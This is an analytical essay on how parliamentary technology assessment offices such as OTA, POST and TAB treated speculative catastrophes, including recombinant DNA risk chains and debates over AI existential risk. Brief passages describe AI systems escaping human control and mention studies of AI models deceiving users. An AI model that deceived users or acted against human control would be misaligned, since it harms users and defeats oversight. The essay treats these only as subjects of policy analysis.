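# How Legislative Technology Assessment Offices Have Handled Speculative Catastrophic Risks

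## What technology assessment offices do for legislatures

A technology assessment office serves a legislature by analysing the likely effects of a technology and the choices open to lawmakers. The US Congress authorised the first one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and closed it in 1995. European parliaments took up the idea in the 1980s. Britain has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the European Parliament has its STOA panel, and France and Germany have offices of their own. Most of their work covers fairly ordinary matters such as energy supply, health care and telecommunications. But they have occasionally had to write about disasters that have never happened, such as an engineered microbe that spreads out of control or an AI system that its makers cannot stop.

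### Why Congress wanted its own advisers

In the early 1960s the US government was spending more and more on research, and most of the people who understood the spending worked for the president. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often had to rely on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects several such complaints. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Charles Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Technical disputes during the Nixon years over a supersonic airliner, a missile defence system and the Trans-Alaska pipeline had made this weakness hard to ignore.

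A second motive for creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was early warning. Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science and later became OTA's first director, worried about the side effects of technology, especially on the environment, and wanted Congress to see them coming. Gregory Kunkle argued in a 1995 article, included in the archive *The OTA Legacy* that OTA's staff published when the office closed, that the wish for independent advice mattered more than the wish for early warning. Congress therefore kept tight control of the office, which became an information agency that answered its requests. An office that waits for a committee to ask will mostly study dangers that some committee already has in mind, and so may overlook remote ones.

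People at the time disagreed about what "technology assessment" meant, including in ways that matter for catastrophic risks. In 1967 Daddario wanted the focus to be on "those consequences that can be predicted with a useful degree of probability", which he took to be mainly short-term. He also recognised uncertain consequences, for which the usual response was more research. In 1971 the Legislative Reference Service (now the Congressional Research Service) gave his old subcommittee a much more demanding definition, which required above all that "catastrophic consequences of each proposed new technology be foreseen and avoided" before the technology became entrenched.

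No assessment of an unprecedented catastrophe can satisfy both definitions. The wording of the 1972 Act is closer to Daddario's, directing OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Congress also told the office to establish cause and effect "where possible" and to point out where there was too little data to support an estimate. The Act therefore allowed OTA to write about improbable or unquantifiable disasters but did not instruct it to look for them.

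### How OTA carried out a study

Under the Act, a study could be requested by the chair of any congressional committee, by OTA's governing board (the Technology Assessment Board), or by the director after consulting the board. In practice, nearly all requests came from committees, usually from the chair and the senior minority member together. OTA's staff then checked whether they had the money, whether they could say anything useful, and whether both parties were interested in the subject. If so, the director sent a proposal to the board, whose six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from each party, decided whether the work went ahead.

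Next the office put together a project team and an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times, suggested other approaches and criticised drafts. Meanwhile the team hired contractors for the larger pieces of analysis, ran workshops and visited sites. The draft report went to reviewers inside and outside the office, sometimes as many as a hundred. Once the director had approved the final text, it went back to the board for release. The requesting committee received the full report and every member of Congress received a summary, and then the report became public. In a 1994 talk, Peter Blair, an assistant director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), said the process usually took 18 to 24 months and had a direct cost of around $500,000.

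When the board voted to release a report, it certified that the staff had considered the relevant interests and sought outside review, but it did not endorse the contents. Blair described a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of the options in it. Blair thought the member had acted properly both times.

OTA seldom gave Congress a recommendation. Its reports set out policy options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and left the choice to lawmakers. Blair explained that Congress probably would not have asked for a study if a consensus course of action had been available. For the same reason, OTA did not ask its panels to agree. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said in 2006 that many members do not want anyone to tell them what to do, but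 do want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons. A board with equal numbers from both parties also probably could not have kept releasing reports that favored one side.

Listing options works well when the reader can weigh them from the information supplied, but less well for a disaster of unknown probability. Whether a costly precaution is sensible then depends almost entirely on how seriously one takes the danger, which a list of options does not settle.

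### The European offices

Britain's office, POST, was a fairly direct descendant of OTA. A parliamentary delegation visited OTA in the 1980s, and POST began work in 1989 as a charity funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Parliament took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000, according to the history in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network that links the European offices. Unlike OTA, POST settled on a four-page briefing, the POSTnote, largely because busy members would not read anything longer.

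The page limit has since become a word limit. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett (2026), who heads the office, describes the current routine. POST has 13 permanent staff. A doctoral student on a 13-week fellowship usually does much of the research and drafting under a staff member's supervision, with no more than 15 interviews. The main text may run to 3,600 words, of which the writing guidance allots about 2,100 to all the key issues together. A remote catastrophe therefore has to share this space with regulation, ethics, costs, public opinion and many other issues, and a paragraph or two is a generous share. POST offers no conclusions or recommendations, though a briefing may end with a table of policy considerations. Under its *Editorial policy*, the office does not normally revise a briefing when new information arrives, which is a limitation where a technology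 changes quickly.

The European Parliament launched STOA in 1987. According to CORDIS's *Happy birthday STOA*, this idea too took shape on a visit to OTA. The initials originally stood for Science and Technology Options Assessment, but the body is now called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. EPTA's *European Parliament* describes a panel of 27 members from 11 committees who choose the projects. Officials in the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), manage the projects, but universities, consultancies and individual researchers write most of the studies under contract. These studies are generally expected to assess a range of policy options.

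Germany's debate over whether to create an office lasted from 1973 to 1989 and led to the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, or TAB, which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run under contract since 1990. A group with one member from each parliamentary party selects the topics by consensus and advises on whether to publish the finished reports as official Bundestag papers. According to TAB's *About us*, the staff take no instructions from the Bundestag or from their employer. They also undertake to disclose and justify their value judgements, whereas POST tries to be impartial by drawing no conclusions.

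France departed furthest from the American model. A 1983 law created its parliamentary office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, OPECST, whose 18 deputies and 18 senators write the reports themselves. According to the Assemblée nationale's *L'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2023), a deputy and a senator usually write each study together, one from the majority and one from the opposition. They hold hearings, do their own analysis and present conclusions and recommendations to their colleagues, who vote on publication. They can demand documents and inspect state bodies on site; in 2011 two of them made unannounced visits to nuclear power stations. Full studies take six to 18 months and run to hundreds of pages. Since the 2017–2022 parliament the office has also issued four-page notes modelled on British ones.

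These four offices founded the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) in 1990 with a Dutch and a Danish office, according to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*. The network has a light structure and now lists 14 full members and ten associates, including the United States. Its joint reports mostly gather national contributions on a shared theme. For *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, which EPTA (2024) released at its Oslo conference, 19 members each wrote about their own country or region, and the Norwegian office added a synthesis.

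### Other bodies that advise lawmakers

Legislatures also get technical advice from other sources, and the documents can look alike but carry quite different authority. In Washington, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits and evaluates government programmes. Since 2002 it has also produced some technology assessments at Congress's direction, with 16 published by 2019, partly filling the gap that OTA left. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions, usually within hours, days or weeks, though its longer reports take several months. It has no statutory duty to assess technologies. The National Academies, a private non-profit body with a congressional charter, convene experts who try to agree on what the evidence supports, and often on what Congress should do.

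In London, the House of Commons Library handles members' quicker needs, such as briefings for debates and help with constituents' problems. Select committees are cross-party groups of members who take evidence and publish conclusions and recommendations, to which the government has to reply. They often draw on POSTnotes for facts and definitions, so the same material can appear in both POSTnotes and committee reports. But a select committee that calls for a new law is taking a position, whereas POST only reports such calls when others make them.

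### Harms without a track record

A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible harm of extreme size that has never occurred, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. The word "speculative" describes the state of the evidence and does not imply that the harm is unlikely. Dam failures can be terrible, but dams have failed often enough for engineers to count the cases. No such record existed in the 1970s for an epidemic caused by recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, or later for runaway machines in molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of objects atom by atom. None exists now for loss of control over AI, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

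Speculative catastrophic risks are awkward for a technology assessment office to handle, partly because of the lack of numbers. The 1972 Act required OTA to estimate and compare impacts, and POST's staff try to base their briefings on the most robust evidence they can find. The evidence for a speculative catastrophe is mostly argument, made up of a proposed chain of causes, a few experiments that test some of the links, and expert opinion about the rest. Omitting the risk because the evidence is poor would treat a lack of data as reassurance, but covering it means relying on a kind of reasoning that the office would distrust on other subjects.

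Experts tend to disagree about speculative catastrophic risks, and reporting the range of their views is of limited help. A reader who learns that some scientists fear a disaster and others dismiss it still does not know how many are on each side, who has studied the matter, or whether they disagree about the facts or about how much caution a small chance warrants. An office can supply some of this information, but only by judging the experts, which is close to drawing the conclusion it has promised to leave to others.

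Legislators' timetables favour near-term topics. A member of the House of Representatives serves a two-year term, about as long as one OTA study took. Critics faulted OTA for reporting after Congress had decided, and some also accused it of concentrating on long-range studies at the expense of what committees needed. POST ranks proposed topics partly by their timeliness and usefulness for parliamentary work. These criteria are sensible for a small office with many customers, but they favour a bill due next spring over a danger that may be decades off or may never come.

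An office also needs to look impartial, and its survival may depend on it. OTA faced this problem in the 1980s over President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The system did not exist, so any verdict on it was a forecast. After OTA published a sceptical study, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, alleged in 1984 that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Rush Holt, a former congressman, said decades later that OTA's people had thought the technology would not work as claimed and had simply said so. Both accounts are in the Congressional Research Service history, and they show how easily people can treat a forecast that nobody can yet check as a sign of the forecaster's politics.

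Richard Sclove, in a Wilson Center report that the same history quotes, objected that OTA had sometimes made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, because value judgements go into the framing of any study. With speculative catastrophes, the framing may be most of what a study communicates. A whole chapter on a danger signals that it is serious, while a passing mention suggests that it is a curiosity. Omitting the danger doesn't avoid the problem, because legislators may then never think to ask about it.

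This raises two questions about the offices' record. The first is how they described such risks: what they treated as plausible, what evidence they relied on, how they handled disagreement and what they told lawmakers they could do. The second is whether those descriptions changed a law, or at least a decision by somebody with power over the technology.

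## Arguments for and against studying speculative catastrophes

A legislature could reasonably tell its advisers to leave such disasters alone until there is something to measure. The main argument against doing so rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

expected loss = probability × harm

An accident with a one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth has an expected loss of 6,500 deaths, given the world population of 6.5 billion used in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). By contrast, an extra one in a million chance of a house fire is hardly worth anyone's time. Governments already reason this way about asteroids, spending large sums to assess the danger even though experts put the annual chance of a large impact at roughly one in a billion.

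One might object that a remote chance of losing everyone is not the same as 6,500 certain deaths. Ord and colleagues replied that people who dislike risk would rate the remote chance as worse, so the expected loss is a minimum. Their estimate also left out the future generations who would never live, which they thought might be the largest part of the loss.

A more awkward objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses this objection for AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that only helps someone who already puts some trust in those probabilities. Ord and colleagues have a better answer to a similar worry, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody can suggest how a falling pencil would destroy the world,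 so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two expected losses cancel out. An office can therefore ask for a plausible mechanism before it spends time on a risk, although plenty of bad ideas would pass this test.

### How far to trust a very small number

A committee that reads that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion might well stop there. Ord and colleagues argued that it shouldn't, because the expert who produced the number could have made a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, the report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. The committee needs P(X):

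P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is the product of these two chances, one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. For a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected loss rises from 6.5 deaths to about 6,500.

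The chance that the expert's argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate, based on biomedical papers, that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions catch only some errors. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill.

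Mistakes can occur in the arithmetic, in the model of the particular case, or in the background theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but the theory he relied on was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay.

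The closest parallel to a speculative catastrophe is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some physicists had wondered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The analysis relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars and planets we can see. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Observers can only exist where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion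 per year.

Physicists sometimes quote far smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

The weak point in this reasoning is P(X|not A), the risk that remains if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what value to give it. The thousandfold increase in the example depends on the value assumed, since the total would stay at one in a billion if P(X|not A) were also one in a billion. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the remaining risk would have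 to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume so low a figure without a further argument. A physicist could answer that a flawed safety report leaves us knowing only what we knew before anyone wrote it, and that few people would then have put the chance of the Earth's destruction as high as one in 700.

The formula can also lower an estimate. If an argument makes disaster look almost certain, the possibility that the argument is mistaken should reduce the estimated probability. The correction makes little difference to moderate probabilities, so it is most useful when someone offers a very small number as reassurance or builds one up from several steps, as OTA invited readers to do with its chain of probabilities for recombinant DNA.

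An office can use the idea without calculating anything, by asking what protects people if the main safety argument is wrong. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had several such layers of argument: that tiny black holes would decay, that if they didn't they would probably keep their electric charge, and that if they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would rule out the ones that could consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues also recommended having one team assess the risk and another try to demonstrate it, which seems sensible for a legislature to fund.

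### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that too many people were working on remote possibilities. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised a habit in writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. An author begins a sentence with "if" and a technology that might never exist, then describes a consequence that needs attention now, as if the technology were no longer hypothetical. As Nordmann put it, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

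One of Nordmann's examples concerns devices that let paralysed people spell out words through electrodes. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40, and at a similar rate of progress it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts, so there was nothing to extrapolate. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

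Nordmann also objected that some authors shifted the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away was as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years therefore deserved consideration. Nordmann complained that this treats a lack of certainty as a reason to take something seriously. People worried about the climate had to produce evidence, and he saw no reason to excuse others.

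Requiring convincing evidence of a danger before preparing for it is fair where evidence accumulates before the harm, as it did with climate change. The requirement is harder to apply to an accident that might give no clear warning. If the disaster itself would be the first convincing evidence, waiting for that evidence amounts to deciding not to prepare. It would be more reasonable to require something short of proof, such as a tested link in the proposed chain of causes. Bostrom's conclusion was also fairly modest, since he argued for considering the possibility, not for expecting it.

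Nordmann also urged caution because ethical attention is scarce. While people debated mind-reading machines, they paid too little attention to deep brain stimulation, which already altered patients' movements and moods. Parliamentary offices face the same problem, because in a briefing as short as a POSTnote, every paragraph about extinction displaces one about something else. How much space a risk deserves depends on how much an extra hour of work would reduce the expected loss, not on the size of that loss alone. A huge risk that no committee can affect may deserve less space than a smaller one that a simple rule would prevent.

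Still, Nordmann did not measure how much attention remote dangers take from present ones. The two may compete for the same pages, but a hearing about a remote danger could also teach a committee about existing technology. His argument that nobody can intelligibly imagine an "enhanced" humanity doesn't apply to catastrophes, since people understand what it would mean for everyone to die.

Nordmann did think, however, that critics should examine speculative visions used to justify currently funded research. Companies now raise money on the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. By Nordmann's own test, that vision deserves scrutiny.

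### Examining the visions themselves

Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher, heads Germany's parliamentary office, TAB, and the Karlsruhe institute that runs it, ITAS. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald answered Nordmann by pointing out that a vision can have large effects even if it never comes true. Germany spent about seven billion Deutsche Mark on a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar because of the promise of almost unlimited nuclear energy. The finished reactor never produced any electricity. Eric Drexler's proposed assembler, the machine that molecular manufacturing would depend on, had in Grunwald's view made no technical progress, but it helped shape public debate and the funding of nanotechnology in the United States.

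Grunwald therefore wants assessors to study the visions themselves, an approach called vision assessment. Assessors sort the parts of a vision into established knowledge, estimates that present knowledge supports, and values, convenient assumptions or fantasy. They also ask who produced the vision and for what purpose. For a story in which AI escapes human control, an assessor might separate what existing systems can do from what the author expects of later ones, and then ask why anyone would fail to switch the system off.

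This is a good way to avoid the slide from "if" to "then", but Grunwald says that interpreting pictures of the future tells us hardly anything about the future and a good deal about ourselves. A committee deciding whether to restrict an experiment also needs to know whether the experiment is dangerous, which an account of the hopes and fears behind the debate can't establish. Vision assessment also has critics within the field, including Karafyllis (2009), who questioned in *Facts or fiction?* whether it was an appropriate tool for technology assessment, on methodological and ethical grounds among others.

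Grunwald also points out that a warning may have been sound even if the disaster it predicted never happened. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* described a future without birds if pesticide use continued. That future didn't arrive, partly because the book helped bring about restrictions on DDT. But the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warning worked, so an office has to find out what people did in response.

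The timing of an assessment is a problem for both sides. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, lawmakers can change a technology fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, too many people and businesses depend on the technology for lawmakers to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is poor because many effects become evident only after people deploy a technology and its use grows.

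Collingridge thought governments should favor decisions that people could correct if they turned out badly, rather than try harder to predict. This is good advice for most harms, but it doesn't work for an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody can correct the decision afterward. An early study could still be worthwhile if it identified the steps that would be hard to undo, even if it couldn't estimate how likely the disaster was.

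### A recent attack on AI catastrophe narratives

The essays STOA collected in 2018 showed sharp disagreement about the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) have since taken Nordmann's side and applied his argument to the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" together with AI, and for phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates, screening abstracts and excluding others as they read. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 papers, examining how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and what it said about economic and social conditions.

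Bareis and colleagues were critical of the papers they reviewed. Many papers linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without showing how a machine would acquire them. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. One paper put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%, and another speculated that language-based agents could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argued that such figures make an opinion look objective. Almost none of the papers considered the chips, data centres, money and politics on which AI depends. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that slowing hardware progress and declining research productivity undermine the idea of explosive growth in machine intelligence.

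Bareis and colleagues also objected to doom stories being used as promotion. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to escape human control gains attention from journalists, politicians and investors. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritize, and they wanted more attention to present harms and to the power of large technology companies.

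The review came from researchers with close ties to TAB, the German parliamentary office. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* lists Reinhard Heil as leader of the project behind the review, with Jascha Bareis and Clemens Ackerl on the team. EPTA describes TAB as an independent scientific unit of ITAS and notes that the two cooperate on research and methods. The federal research ministry funded the work, and the review is an academic article, not advice from TAB to the Bundestag. It shows what some researchers at ITAS think of the subject.

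The best reply is that a collection of poor arguments for a danger isn't evidence of safety. Even if every alarming paper in the sample were unsound, a legislator would still need P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe given that those papers' arguments fail. Bareis and colleagues don't estimate this probability, yet their advice about priorities depends on it being fairly low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the related point that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. An office that refuses to give a number may still have to say whether the probability is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

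Bareis and colleagues' criticism of talk about consciousness also misses the stronger version of the worry. Leonard Dung, whose work is in their sample, describes the systems as superior to humans in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. A system could have those abilities without feeling anything. Bareis and colleagues also object to definitions like Dung's, which they say borrow from engineering and invite comparisons between people and machines. But a system's abilities are surely what matter to someone trying to stop it.

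The sample is another weakness. The authors chose indexed, peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be more rigorous, and they acknowledged that the databases do not cover every scientific view. They were mainly concerned about missing critics, but the search could also miss evidence of danger. An experiment on whether AI models deceive their users would not appear if the paper never mentioned extinction or catastrophe, or if it was published only as a preprint or company report. The search also could not find anything published after September 2024. The review is therefore a better guide to how academics wrote about existential risk up to that date than to whether the risk is real.

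The point about promotion is a good reason to check claims from AI companies. But the same companies may want to play down a danger that could bring stricter regulation, and Ord and colleagues warned that wanting a particular answer can bias both advocates and protesters. Bareis and colleagues end with questions to ask about any catastrophe scenario, including who benefits from it and which material conditions it assumes, and most of these would apply equally well to a prediction that nothing will go wrong.

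## What the offices wrote about genetic engineering

In 1976, 30 members of the House of Representatives asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study recombinant DNA. Two committees later backed a broader study, and most of the resulting report, *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), concerns drugs, chemicals, crops and farm animals. But two of its 13 chapters deal with risk and regulation, which show how OTA handled the fear that a laboratory might start a new epidemic.

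The fear went back to a proposal to join the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 doesn't harm monkeys, but it can cause cancer in mice and hamsters and makes human cells in a dish behave like cancer cells. People imagined that a researcher might accidentally take in the altered bacteria, which would carry the virus into the intestine and start an epidemic of cancer. Nobody had shown that SV40 caused cancer in humans. Still, in 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone such experiments, as well as some that would move genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into new species of bacteria. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments with higher estimated risk.

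### The chain of probabilities

OTA thought there was little point in asking how much risk recombinant DNA posed in general. An analyst first had to name a harm, such as a particular disease, and say whether it would affect one person or a whole population. This was difficult because nobody knew of any dangerous accidents, so people argued from analogies. Some said an engineered microbe might spread like the Brazilian water hyacinth, which infested waterways across the American South after its introduction in the late 19th century. Others replied that a microbe with less than 1% new genes was hardly a newcomer like the hyacinth. OTA conceded that no scientific method could settle which analogy to use.

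Once people agreed on a harm, they could break it into the events that would all have to happen. For an accident with an engineered microbe, OTA's chain had these links:

1. A hazardous gene gets into the microbe by accident (P₁).
2. The microbe escapes into the environment (P₂).
3. It multiplies and establishes itself there (P₃).
4. It produces the factor that causes disease (P₄).

The probability of the harm is the product:

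P(harm) = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄

The product of the steps' probabilities can't be larger than the probability of the least likely step, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number bigger. If four steps had chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, the product would be 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the least likely step. A precaution that makes any step less likely lowers the product, and if any step is impossible, the product is zero.

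OTA listed the steps that could lead to an epidemic but assigned no probabilities to them, so Congress got no estimate of how likely an epidemic was. OTA said that analysts could use past experiments to estimate the chance that an organism would escape, since some escape was almost certain on an open bench and much less likely in a sealed laboratory. It offered no similar record for the other steps.

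The multiplication also needs more care than OTA gave it. Each step's probability must be calculated given that the earlier steps have happened, and the steps may not be independent because they may share a cause. A careless laboratory, for example, might let microbes out and also use a hardier strain than the rules allowed. If escape and survival each have a chance of 1 in 100, treating them as independent gives a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. But if half of the escapes involve strains that survive, the combined chance is 1 in 200. That is still lower than the chance of either step alone, as it must be, but it is 50 times the result of the simple multiplication.

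The chain also covers only one experiment and one kind of harm. If each experiment had a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, 100,000 experiments would bring the chance of at least one disaster to about 1 in 100. OTA acknowledged that the kinds of damage people could think up were "limited only by imagination" and that each would need its own assessment. A harm that nobody has listed is left out of the total, as if its probability were zero. OTA's remark about a step with no chance of happening is also of limited use here, because OTA argued a few pages later that nobody could prove that recombinant DNA would never cause harm.

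### The polyoma experiment

Researchers could test some of the links. In a 1979 paper that OTA relied on, Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin reported putting DNA from polyoma, a tumour virus, into *E. coli* and exposing animals to the bacteria. They chose polyoma as a worst case because it was the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters, and a few molecules of its DNA could cause tumours when injected directly. The animals developed no tumours. If polyoma was harmless in this form, other tumour viruses probably were too.

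Most specialists accepted this conclusion, but some argued that there might be "something special" about polyoma that stopped it from working inside a bacterium. At a meeting of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, someone suggested repeating the experiment with several other viruses. OTA wrote that the number needed depended on how a person perceived the risk.

Choosing the most infective virus made the experiment much more informative than choosing one at random, but it did not settle the critics' question of whether a virus that infects animals easily on its own is also the most dangerous one inside a bacterium. Testing two or three quite different viruses would have provided evidence on that. The reassuring result was also about viral DNA inside living bacteria. OTA mentioned in a footnote that some combinations of free plasmid (a small ring of DNA used to carry genes) and tumour-virus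 DNA did cause infections.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Plant and animal genes turned out to be structured differently from bacterial genes, so bacteria were unlikely to switch them on by accident. At a 1977 conference, 45 experts concluded that the weakened laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 did not flourish in the human intestine, and that researchers could not make it harmful even by giving it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease. Participants in a 1978 workshop thought that viruses were probably less dangerous inside a bacterium than outside, although a footnote records the objection that bacteria might give viruses a new way to spread.

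OTA concluded that "scenarios of doom or catastrophe are highly unlikely" and attributed this view to a general consensus of specialists in several fields. It gave no numerical probability. It also warned that all the experiments had used one genus of bacterium, so other organisms, such as yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, might need separate assessments. NIH had begun its formal risk assessment programme only in 1979, five years after the moratorium. Until then, the evidence had come from individual contracts, conferences, and experiments designed for other purposes.

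### The insulin calculation

Newspapers had also suggested that *E. coli* engineered to make human insulin might colonise people's intestines and upset their hormones. Participants in a 1980 workshop in Pasadena assumed that all the unlikely events needed for this had already happened, and worked out how much insulin a person would receive.

*E. coli* makes up about 1% of the bacteria in the gut. The participants supposed that the engineered strain had replaced all of it, and that 30% of the protein it made was proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin. This would yield 30 micrograms, equivalent to 0.6 units of insulin. They also assumed that all the proinsulin reached the blood, although the intestine absorbs proteins very poorly. A person normally makes 25 to 30 units of insulin a day, so this would add 2% to 2.4%, which OTA called an imperceptible difference.

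This was the best risk analysis in the chapter because its conclusion didn't depend on any estimate of how likely escape or colonisation was. The calculation does require the bacteria to keep to their usual 1% share of the gut. If they reached 10%, the figure would be 6 units, or at least a fifth of normal production, which would presumably be medically significant.

Similar calculations for several other hormones gave changes of less than 10%. The result was less reassuring for interferon, an antiviral protein then being tested as a cancer drug. The bacteria could release about 70 micrograms, the maximum daily dose in cancer therapy at the time, and nobody knew what long-term exposure would do. OTA expected experiments with strains producing large amounts to be monitored.

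A calculation like this works when the dose and effect are known and there is a natural limit. It couldn't have settled the original fear about SV40, because an infection that passes from person to person has no such limit. OTA therefore quantified the milder harm but described the catastrophe only in words.

### Deliberate misuse

OTA gave only a few paragraphs to the possibility that someone might deliberately cause an epidemic. It noted that earlier discussions had recognised the possibility but minimised its likelihood, and it largely did the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1975, banned the development of biological weapons, and OTA wrote that one had to assume the signatories had acted in good faith. It added that armies would have trouble controlling the spread of a disease and protecting their own side, and that terrorists would need considerable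 scientific skill to make anything worse than the viruses and toxin-producing bacteria they could already obtain.

These were reasonable points about motives and skills, but OTA admitted it had "no way to judge the likelihood" of developments in this area. It also noted in a footnote that the ban on stockpiling did not cover research into new agents. It didn't consider what would happen if a government signed the treaty and cheated, a strange omission given that the same chapter worked through very unlikely accidents with insulin.

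OTA's chain of probabilities is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because it began with the accidental incorporation of a gene. A careful attacker would choose the hazardous gene, release the microbe on purpose and keep trying if the first attempt failed, so steps that are improbable as accidents could become close to certain. Congress couldn't use the chain to estimate how much malicious intent would raise the risk.

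### Who must prove what

On the burden of proof, OTA then wrote that society had to decide between people who would stop experiments until someone proved them safe and people who would let experiments continue until someone showed that they might cause harm.

OTA recognised that a demand for proof of safety was harder to meet than a demand for proof of harm. An experiment can show that poliovirus causes paralysis, for example, but no experiment can show that it never causes the common cold. Researchers could show that harm from recombinant DNA was unlikely but never that it was impossible, so anyone who insisted on complete proof of safety was asking for a permanent ban, perhaps without realising it. OTA concluded that society must decide how much uncertainty it would accept.

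In the chapter on regulation, OTA went a little further, arguing that if the people who bear a risk should judge whether it is acceptable, the burden must fall on those who want to proceed. OTA thought scientists had accepted this burden when they agreed to the moratorium, and that NIH had kept to it by requiring that any action under its guidelines present "no significant risk to health or the environment". This is a sensible middle position, since evidence can show that a risk is not significant. But it leaves open who decides what is significant, and in practice the director of NIH decided.

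OTA wrote that scientists were qualified to estimate physical risk, but that deciding whether a risk was acceptable meant choosing among values, which only the political process could do. It said scientists might be less qualified than other well-informed people to make that choice when it involved restricting their own research. In a footnote, OTA conceded that the two tasks are hard to separate, because scientists' values affect how they read the data and politicians may not understand the risks well enough.

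OTA had good reason to leave this judgement to Congress, which had never asked it to choose society's values. But it could have made the choice easier by stating what someone would have to believe about each step of the chain to support a ban, or to support no rules at all. Members could then have seen where they disagreed.

### The guidelines and the companies outside them

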